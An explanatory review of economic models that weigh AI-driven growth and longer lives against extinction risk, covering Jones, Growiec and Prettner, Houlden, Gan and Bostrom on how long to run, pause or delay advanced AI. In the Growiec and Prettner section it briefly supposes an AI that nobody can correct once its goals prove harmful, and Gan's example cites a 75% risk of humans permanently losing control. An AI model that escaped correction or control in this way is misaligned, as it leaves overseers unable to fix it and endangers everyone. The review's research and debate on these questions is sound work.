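When ζ is 1, as in the "Russian roulette" model from Jones's 2016 paper and his later model of AI, ten inventions with a 1% risk each carry the same total risk whether they arrive over ten years or a hundred. Only stopping before the last of them would lower that total. Ord's complaint still applies, because faster progress would bring any catastrophe sooner. A ζ above 1 is plausible if people make more mistakes when they hurry, or if regulators can't keep up.

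Once the planner has started to give up consumption for safety, the threshold for ζ below which faster progress lowers total risk rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the example with β = 2 and γ = 1.5. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, which justifies spending more on safety that year, and the model assumes that one safety measure covers every experiment under way at the time. This is true of testing wastewater for new diseases but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory needs for itself, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model overstates the advantage of faster progress. In their simulation, the planner does not start spending on safety until about 2049, so the threshold is still 1 for any rush of risky inventions in the next two decades.

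The world probably faces both kinds of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that crossing the next stretch of technology at the present speed carries 8 points of state risk and 2 points of transition risk, and that ζ is 2. Doubling the speed halves the first and doubles the second, for a total of 8 points instead of 10. Doubling it again brings the total back to 10, and halving the original speed gives 17. The safest speed is therefore twice the present one. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below it there is no conflict between consumption and safety. Progress could still be too fast, and this limit may matter first for AI.

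### If safety policy comes late or never

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who makes the best choice at every moment, which real governments don't do. Ord once estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year, or about 0.00014% of world consumption, specifically on preventing existential catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and any spending against smaller disasters that would also help against large ones.

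Their appendix contains a measure of how far this falls short. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that current policy is far from the best even for a government that discounts the future in the usual way. They estimated that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would reduce the risk of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Giving up about 0.06% of consumption would therefore remove at least a twentieth of the risk, which implies that β is at least 87, whereas the simulation uses 2. With a β of 87 and the simulation's other values, the planner would already be giving up about 3% of consumption and would have eliminated more than nine-tenths of the risk. This extrapolates the formula a long way, but even if the true effort is a thousand times Ord's figure, it is about a twentieth of what the planner would choose.

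Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that faster growth can help even if policy is poor now, provided it leads governments to take safety seriously sooner. Slowing down reduces risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh this benefit. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulation, since tighter regulation is a large part of what makes the richer future safe.

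The effect of faster progress on total risk depends mainly on what makes governments act. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% today, grows by 2% a year as technology advances, and drops to zero when good policy arrives in 25 years. In one version, policy arrives when the world reaches a certain level of wealth and technology, so a leap forward brings it sooner. In the other, it arrives on a fixed date, perhaps because a new generation of politicians takes over or an international treaty takes that long to negotiate.

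| What brings good policy | Total risk without a leap | Total risk after a ten-year leap |
|---|---|---|
| A level of wealth and technology | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| A fixed date | 3.2% | 3.9% |

In the first case, the leap removes ten years of danger. In the second, the wait is just as long, and technology is more dangerous in the meantime. With these numbers, the leap lowers risk on average if the chance that policy follows wealth and technology is at least 40%.

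If good policy never arrives and the hazard keeps growing by 2% a year, catastrophe is certain with or without the leap. Humanity has an even chance of lasting about 135 years without the leap and about 126 with it. Ten years of progress therefore bring catastrophe forward by about nine years, which is nearly Ord's bad case. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar assumption about a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risks. In that world, the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so faster growth always makes extinction more likely in any given year.

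Clancy finds some reason to expect a turn toward safety in how research responded to AIDS and Covid-19. Scientists moved quickly into both fields. Doctors reported the first AIDS cases in 1981, and drug combinations that control the virus came into use in 1996, while Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year. But both efforts began after people had started dying. This suggests that a first engineered pandemic would bring a great deal of money and talent into preventing the next one, but such a response can't protect against a first catastrophe that leaves no survivors. The wealthy planner in the model is supposed to spend the money before any catastrophe happens.

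Clancy's other evidence is that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected the danger to decline after 2050. The biosecurity experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity falls from 0.58% during the time of perils to about 0.12% in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a fall from 0.08% to about 0.05%. The experts' decline is large with or without Clancy's assumption that the danger jumps in 2038, but the superforecasters' decline depends on it, because their average for 2022 to 2050 is hardly higher than their average afterwards.

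A forecast of falling danger supports the idea that the perils will end, but we can't tell from the forecast alone why the danger would fall. If the forecasters expect richer countries to pay for better detection and vaccines, a year of extra progress would make us safer sooner. If they expect AI to provide the protection, and academic science hardly affects when that happens, a year of extra science only makes the danger arrive earlier.

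## How much extinction risk AI-driven growth could justify

In Clancy's model, the average person waits 74 years for the benefits of a year of science, and most people would survive even a terrible pandemic to enjoy them. Economists who model advanced AI drop both assumptions. They suppose that if AI automates research, growth could rise from about 2% a year to 10% or more. At 10%, incomes would double every seven years, and people alive today would see much of the gain. The danger in these models is that AI kills everyone, leaving no later generations to benefit.

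### Running AI for a limited time

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asked how long a society should run such an AI before switching it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk *m*. After *T* years, consumption is *e*^(*gT*) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity is still alive is *e*^(−*mT*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant forever. Population size and the discount rate then scale every outcome equally, so they don't affect the best *T*.

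Let *v* now stand for the value of a year of life at the start, measured in years of consumption. With log utility, which Clancy also uses, running AI for *T* years raises the utility of a year from *v* to *v* + *gT*. Extinction counts as zero. A planner who wants the highest expected utility therefore maximizes

e^(−mT) × (v + gT)

One more year of AI adds *g* to utility, but puts all of *v* + *gT* at a risk of *m*. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

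g = m(v + gT), so T = (g/m − v)/g

Jones takes *v* from American figures. A typical value for the life of a 40-year-old is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, which is about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, then

T = (0.10/0.01 − 6)/0.10 = 40 years

Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about one in three. Jones reports the same figures in the paper's table of results.

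If the yearly risk is 2% instead, *g*/*m* is 5, which is already less than 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones says the 1% and 2% figures are both made up, and our uncertainty about the true risk surely includes both. The answer is almost as sensitive to *v*. In a later paper he puts yearly consumption at $56,000, which would lower *v* to about 4.5. The planner would then run the AI for about five years at a 2% risk, and for 55 years at 1%.

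The planner also gains surprisingly little from the full 40 years, which raise expected utility by 12%, from 6 to 6.70. Stopping after 20 years would raise it to 6.55, more than three-quarters of that gain, with an 18% chance of extinction instead of 33%. Even a slight reason for caution that the model leaves out would justify stopping much sooner.

### When extra consumption is worth less

The one-in-three gamble depends on log utility, where γ is 1. Jones repeats the calculation with higher values of γ, which make extra consumption lose its value faster, and keeps growth at 10%, the yearly risk at 1% and *v* at 6.

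| γ | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. If γ is 2 and *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/*c*. That is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is 7*c* − 1. Once people are 57% richer, this value reaches 10 and another year of AI isn't worth the risk.

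Jones points out that rich and poor people would therefore disagree about AI, even with the same preferences and the same forecast. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. At a 1% risk, the poorer person would want to run the AI for about 11 years, and the richer one would never want to start it. Neither can take the gamble alone, because extinction would kill both.

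In this model, switching off the AI also ends all growth, which makes AI look better than it should. Tom Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post about Jones's paper, let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. For near-log utility, 10% growth with AI and a 1% risk, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15. The formula for log utility isn't in his post, but it is easy to derive. If *g*₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate,

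T = ((g − g₀)/m − v − g₀/ρ)/g

AI now adds only *g* − *g*₀ to growth, and extinction also destroys the growth that would have happened anyway. The formula gives 15 years at a discount rate of 4%, 10 years at 2%, and zero at 1%. So even with log utility, a planner who gives enough weight to the future would refuse a gamble that Jones's planner takes for 40 years.

### Why longer lives justify more risk

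Jones's fuller model allows for growth without AI and for better medicine with it. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction, and if humanity survives, growth is 10% a year instead of 2%. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile, and repeats the calculation for a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite.

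| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth, because utility is already near its upper limit. Halving the death rate makes a far larger difference. Jones (2025) explains in slides for a talk that people who already live well don't need a fourth flat-screen television but would like more years of life.

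Jones discounts the future by 1% a year plus the death rate, for a total of 2% without AI and 1.5% with it. The discounted number of life-years is therefore 1/0.02 = 50 without AI and 1/0.015 ≈ 67 with it. A 25% chance of extinction would bring the expected number with AI back down to 50, so the planner can accept a risk of up to about 25% for the longer lives alone. Medicine adds years of life and extinction removes them, so the two trade off one for one. Higher incomes raise the acceptable risk by only a few more percentage points, because each further rise in income adds less utility than the last.

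Houlden shows that if each year of AI also makes the population 0.5% larger, this cancels half of a 1% extinction risk in the simple model. If it makes the population 1% larger, the planner never has a reason to stop running the AI. Many readers will object to a model in which extra people make up for the chance that everybody dies, rather than take this result as a reason to run the AI.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the tolerable extinction risk. Jones lowers the discount rate so that the sum of the discount rate and the death rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% if AI halves the death rate. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the tolerable risk for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the discounted number of life-years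 is about 2,000 with AI and 182 without it.

The 91% depends on two debatable assumptions. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and much of the gain comes from additional people rather than longer lives. He tests this by considering a world where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50% without discounting, which is lower but still enormous.

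Jones also assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever, but ordinary medicine may well achieve the same reduction later. If it halved the death rate after a century, the health gain alone would justify a 38% risk at the low discount rate, instead of 91%. At the original discount rate, the figure would only fall from 25% to 22%. These are not Jones's figures. A planner with a low discount rate should therefore care a great deal about whether AI is the only way to lengthen lives or just the fastest.

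The tolerable extinction risk depends on how much value a larger population adds, which is disputed. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a forum post by harsimony (2024), assumes that AI would double population growth from 1% to 2%. The tolerable risk is then 52% if every additional person counts in full, 36% if the value of population rises with its logarithm, and 8% if it levels off more sharply. The 36% figure is doubtful because harsimony sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the people now alive are given no value.

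### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner derive a much stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and a planner discounts the future at 3%. With γ at 1.5, their preferred value, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with γ at 2.

Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% extinction risk when γ is 2, over 4,000 times the risk accepted in Growiec and Prettner's paper. The discount and growth rates are too similar to explain the gap. The two papers differ mainly in the value they give a year of life. Jones sets it at six years of consumption for every γ. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results can be reproduced by setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum.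 This looks like a figure in dollars, with survival costing one dollar a year. At that level of consumption, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility, 430 years when γ is 1.5, and 47,000 years when γ is 2.

Studies of people's choices have found nothing close to those last two values. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, with everything else unchanged, the limit for γ = 1.5 is about 16% instead of 0.28%. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it casts serious doubt on the claim that realistic risk aversion rules out any AI that isn't almost perfectly safe.

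Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that is certain but delayed. On their preferred figures, the planner would accept it if it came at least 196 years after AI takes over. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. Without discounting, the planner would never accept it, because that would mean giving up an endless future, which has infinite value, for one with finite value. This argument doesn't help in judging a gamble that humanity might survive, because a 90% chance of infinite value is still infinite.

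For such gambles, the effect of patience depends on γ. When the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%, the tolerable risk rises from 45% to 88% with log utility, but falls from 0.28% to 0.08% when γ is 1.5. With log utility, 30% growth makes every later century better than it would have been. When γ is 1.5, utility has a ceiling that ordinary growth eventually gets close to, so a patient planner gains little by getting there sooner.

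They also allow for an AI that starts out safe but that nobody can correct if its goals later prove harmful. On their preferred figures, the planner accepts at most a 1.2% chance that such an AI causes extinction after 50 years. If the yearly hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never builds the AI.

### Paying for safety or waiting for it

So far, the planner can only accept or refuse a given risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes instead that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He notes that during Covid-19, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

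Jones's main case gives no weight to future generations. It assumes a 1% extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of GDP a year. Across ten million simulations with varied inputs and no weight on future generations, recommended spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations, no spending is justified, mostly because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

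The recommendation to spend 15.8% of GDP a year is hard to reconcile with the paper's inputs, at least in the March 2025 version. Over ten years, that spending adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.6 years of consumption if a life is valued at 180 years of consumption. The model appears to count ten years of protection but only one year of spending. If both cover ten years, the best selfish choice in the main case is to spend nothing, and spending becomes worthwhile only at risks above about 2.4%.

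Jones's broader point can still hold. In a survey he cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even without counting anyone in the future. At 1%, counting one future generation raises the optimal spending from nothing to nearly 3%. So when the risk is low, whether future people count matters more than Jones suggests.

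Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay far more: with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But this result is of little use for deciding what anyone should pay now, because it assumes that 30% growth continues forever, which would make people about ten trillion times richer within a century.

Another way to lower the risk is to wait. Houlden imagines an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause that cuts this risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises the value of the future by as much as 3.27% in some of his cases, but lowers it by a fraction of a percent in others because it delays the growth.

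He then searched for the best length of pause, assuming the risk fell by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a 13-year pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%. His original results favored a pause only if the risk fell quickly and people either discounted the future little or kept valuing extra consumption highly. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had found only the best pause near the search's starting point, not the best overall. The corrected code shows that some pauses are worthwhile where the original showed none, but he left the old table in place, so its zeros, which indicate no pause, are unreliable. He also cautions that waiting is unlikely to make AI safer unless people use the time for safety research.

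### One planner and one known risk

No single planner controls the pace of AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the industry faster and the outcome more dangerous. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Knowing how much risk growth could justify won't stop such a race, because a firm that slows down can't make its rivals do the same.

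Competitors may also ignore part of the harm. In the two-player model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the planner waits until the gains outweigh the ruin of both players. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who seem unusually willing to gamble. Their log-utility results may therefore describe what such people would do better than what everyone else would want.

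Even a perfect planner might need to be more cautious than the one Jones describes. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, although he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. One reason, given in Growiec and Prettner's work on impatience, is that births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. The compensation people accept for small risks to their own lives may therefore understate what humanity should demand for a risk to everyone.

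The assumption of constant risk matters as much. If the yearly risk in Jones's log-utility example starts at 1% but rises by 3% a year as the AI improves, the best running time drops from 40 years to about 11. If the risk instead falls by 3% a year, the planner never switches the AI off, and the total chance of extinction levels off at 28%.

Not knowing the risk can make the planner reckless. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 2% yearly risk of extinction, so the average risk is still 1%. With log utility, a planner who must decide without knowing which is true will run the AI forever and accept a 50% chance of extinction, because the gains in the safe case have no limit. A planner who could find out first would run only the safe AI, forever and without risk. This is a strong argument for testing AI before deploying it, but Jones's basic calculation doesn't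 allow for testing.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one AI company. In the model, the danger grows with the AI's abilities, and nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. The AI carries both state risk and transition risk, so a delay helps only if researchers use the time to make it safer. Gan's example uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, developing AI at full speed over 18 months carries a 75% risk that humans permanently lose control.

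Gan's alternative is to put all the company's computing power into safety research first, then follow the original development path some months late. Computing power quadruples each year in the example, so a company that starts a year late can make the same progress with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on danger and delay, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. An 8% risk is still more than the 4.9% that Jones's planner would accept for faster growth alone when γ is 2, but well below the 29% the planner would accept if AI also doubled life expectancy.

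## Counting only people alive today

The planners in most of the economists' models care about people who will be born after AI arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He works out when those people would gain from the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

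In the family example, counting a single generation made the break-even risk zero, because the benefits skipped that generation. Bostrom assumes that the people alive at the launch get the benefits, and his break-even risk is close to 100%.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build AGI to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient gets many more years in better health. The patient may also be better off waiting if a better surgeon will soon be available. Some critics compare building AGI to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks that comparison fails because people are not safe if they decline to play. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other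 causes, and everyone else alive today will die within decades.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everybody's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

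(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. Jones's planner made the same exchange of years for years when accepting a risk of about 25% for doubled lifespans, but here lives become 35 times longer.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good. The limit hardly depends on everyone getting the treatment. If only half the survivors lived for 1,400 years and the rest lived for 40, the average would be 720 years and the limit would still be 94%, even though the outcome would be very unequal.

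Bostrom's calculation shows only that life expectancy would go up despite a 97% risk of extinction, not that such a risk is acceptable all things considered. He later adds some of what the calculation leaves out. A note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that the best timeline overall also depends on important factors that the paper doesn't cover. He sets aside future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

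### How long to wait for better odds

Researchers may be able to make the launch safer if they have more time. In Bostrom's timing model, people face a yearly hazard *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

If the launch happens after *t* years, the expected number of years of life is

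E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by 1,400 years. Setting the slope of *E* to zero shows that waiting pays for as long as the risk is above

p\* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

With no safety progress, *r* is zero and *p\** is 97%, as before. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *p\** is 18.6%. A world that starts at 20% risk should then wait about eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years.

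Very slow and very fast progress both lead to short delays, for different reasons. If the risk falls by 1% a year, *p\** is 69%, and a world at 50% should launch at once because waiting buys so little safety. If the risk halves every year, *p\** is only 3.4%, but a world that starts at 20% gets there in 2.6 years. Long delays require a high initial risk and a rate of progress somewhere in between. (For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a delay of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.)

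He then adds three refinements cumulatively. The delays below are his figures for a risk that falls by 10% a year. The limits in the second column come from applying his assumptions to the choice between now and never.

| What the model counts | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
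| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with each added year worth less than the last | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favors caution because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18.

A better quality of life after the launch favors launching sooner, and it can reverse the effect of discounting. If life would be much better than it is now, a higher discount rate brings the best launch date forward, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. But with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life afterwards would not justify launching at once at a risk above 34%. Above that level, another year of safety work would improve the odds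 enough to outweigh the delay.

The last refinement accounts for the fact that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from studies in health economics. It serves the same purpose as γ in Jones's model but applies to years of life instead of consumption, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

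Launching would still be dangerous after these delays. With all three refinements and a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is about 21%.

### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of only its forerunners, and use it to help with the work. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

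If such a system existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. It would end exactly when the fast progress ends, with the risk at about 10%. The best pause would be 3.5 months for a system with a 5% risk and 6.3 years for one with an 80% risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown that would buy an extra year or two, about as long as the pause for a 20% risk.

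The case for hurrying towards AGI arises when the planner can also choose when it arrives. Bostrom sums up the approach of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that AGI is 20 years away by default and that risk, now 20%, falls by 5% a year until then. The planner would rather have AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 18.7 years ahead of the default date.

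On his schedule, the planner who hurries launches at a risk of about 10%. After 20 years of ordinary safety work and a pause of three and a half months, the risk would be about 5%. The early launch therefore doubles the chance of extinction to spare people alive today two decades of ordinary deaths. If competition then prevented the pause, the risk would be the full 20%. The burst of rapid safety progress is also an assumption, which is plausible but which nobody has measured.

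Pausing also gives researchers time to find out how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know the risk and considers seven levels from 1% to 99% equally likely. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner launches early after repeated passes and waits longer after failures.

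With AGI available today and the schedule above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the middle phase is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. In both cases, these crude tests raise the planner's expected utility by only 3% or 4%, and the gain disappears if the people in charge ignore the results.

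Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work could move to less careful developers, or into military projects if the rules exempt national security. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively afterward. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

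He therefore cares about who pauses. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use up its lead on extra precautions, and its pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy and militarization. A worldwide ban with inspections might restrain military projects, but if it became permanent, nobody anywhere could continue development. He sees more promise in a limited agreement, for instance between the United States and China, to suspend large training runs for a fixed time.

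Most of these warnings concern badly designed or badly timed pauses, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to come true. They are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they can't show that having no pause would be safer.

### Whose risk of death sets the delay

The best delay depends heavily on what the hazard during the wait stands for. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, ignores individual lifespans and asks how to give humanity the best chance of reaching a safe future with superintelligence. Waiting exposes humanity to state risk from other causes at a yearly rate *h*, while launching carries a one-off transition risk *p*. The chance of success after waiting *t* years is

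e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Binder's rule is to wait until the proportional yearly gain in 1 − *p*, the chance that the launch succeeds, equals *h*. If the chance of success would rise from 80% to 82% over the next year, that is a gain of 2.5%, and waiting is worthwhile only if *h* is lower. When the risk falls at a steady rate *r*, the rule says to launch at

p\* = h/(h + r)

This is Bostrom's formula with *m*₁ set to zero, as though a successful launch ended death. The two models are therefore nearly the same, and their results for timing differ because they use different hazards. The table shows the effect for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Its figures are illustrative, and the 0.1% in particular is not an estimate.

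| Yearly hazard *h* | What it stands for | Risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | An existing person's death, in Bostrom's model | 19% | 5 months |
| 0.1% | Human extinction from causes other than AI | 0.9% | 29 years |

Someone who counts only existing people would launch AI almost at once, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 29 years, even if they agree completely about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is getting safer. Waiting that long cuts the total chance of extinction from 20% to about 4%, with roughly 3 percentage points from other causes and 1 from the launch. But at the death rate in Bostrom's model, half of the people now alive would die before the launch.

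*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly concludes that, for humanity as a whole, delaying AI tends to lower total existential risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined, and to raise it if AI is less dangerous. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* took the impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, and argued that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

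Binder was surprised that a risk of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept a much higher risk. By the same rule, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the risk from launching fell to about 9%. Binder fears that publishing a new safety technique could backfire by making the risk low enough for such a government to accept, but still too high for humanity.

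The model only partly supports this fear. With steady safety progress, the government would have reached the same 9% without the new technique, about eight years later. The technique makes matters worse only if others could have used those years to stop the launch or persuade the government to wait.

### Too many deaths

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the years that matter most. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, it implies around 560,000 deaths a day, but he quotes 170,000, which is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. At a constant rate of 0.76%, Binder's rule gives a delay of about 10 years in the same example, and Bostrom's own formula gives 11.

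The 2.5% comes from turning an average of 40 remaining years into a constant yearly risk of death. Real people face a low risk for decades and a high one in old age. The average can still be 40 years, so this doesn't affect the 97% limit, but assuming a constant risk greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait, and so exaggerates the harm of waiting.

A constant yearly death risk of 0.76% errs in the other direction, because the people now alive will face a higher risk as they age. If their risk starts at 0.76% and rises by 3.7% a year, which keeps their average remaining life at 40 years, the best delay is about eight years and the risk of catastrophe at launch is about 8%. With Bostrom's constant death risk, the best delay was eight months and the risk at launch was nearly 19%. The correction and its figures are not Bostrom's, but they need no new assumption about AI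 or ethics.

The correction matters less if people are impatient for a better life, because the discount rate then provides much of the reason to hurry that the inflated death rate provided before. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the correction increases the best delay from zero to about two years.

Bostrom varies mortality later in the paper, but only from the moment AGI exists. In one version the rate drops to 1/1,400 while people wait to deploy the system, and in another it doubles to 1/20. Both versions keep the rate at 1/40 until AGI exists, so neither corrects the starting figure. With AGI available today, a 20% risk and the schedule of safety progress described above, the best pause is 1.3 years whether the rate is 1/40 or 1/1,400. The true rate lies between the two, so the best pause is still short after the correction.

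For a 50% risk, the same change in the hazard lengthens the pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, so the correction could matter there. The advice to hurry towards AGI is also more sensitive to the correction. At 2.5% a year, 39% of the people now alive die within 20 years. If mortality instead starts at 0.76% and rises as above, about 20% die, so a 20-year wait harms existing people about half as much as he assumes.

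Medicine could reduce the harm of waiting further. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that a treatment will arrive within five years, without AGI, and slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting 10 years does today. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away. He doesn't estimate how likely it is. This is a significant gap because such a treatment is the main way existing people could have both long lives and a safe launch.

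The group of "people alive today" also changes over time. In the corrected example, the people now alive would choose to launch after about eight years. By then some of them will have died and children will have been born, so the living population will be younger than the original group. If everyone alive at each date decides afresh, and the death rate stays near 0.76%, they launch after about 11 years. Bostrom mentions a more extreme possibility, in which the people in power are never very old or very sick and each new group of them finds its own reasons to wait.

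### The old, the young and the worst off

An average also hides conflicts between people of different ages. Bostrom discusses these without numbers, but his formula can be used to make rough estimates. If the risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a healthy 25-year-old whose yearly risk of death starts at 0.07% and doubles every eight years does best if the launch happens in about 19 years. An 80-year-old with a 5% yearly risk of death does best if the launch happens now, and gains from an immediate launch at any launch risk up to about 32%.

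Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that doing so would shorten the best delay. Sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick may die before the odds improve. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their lives are shorter.

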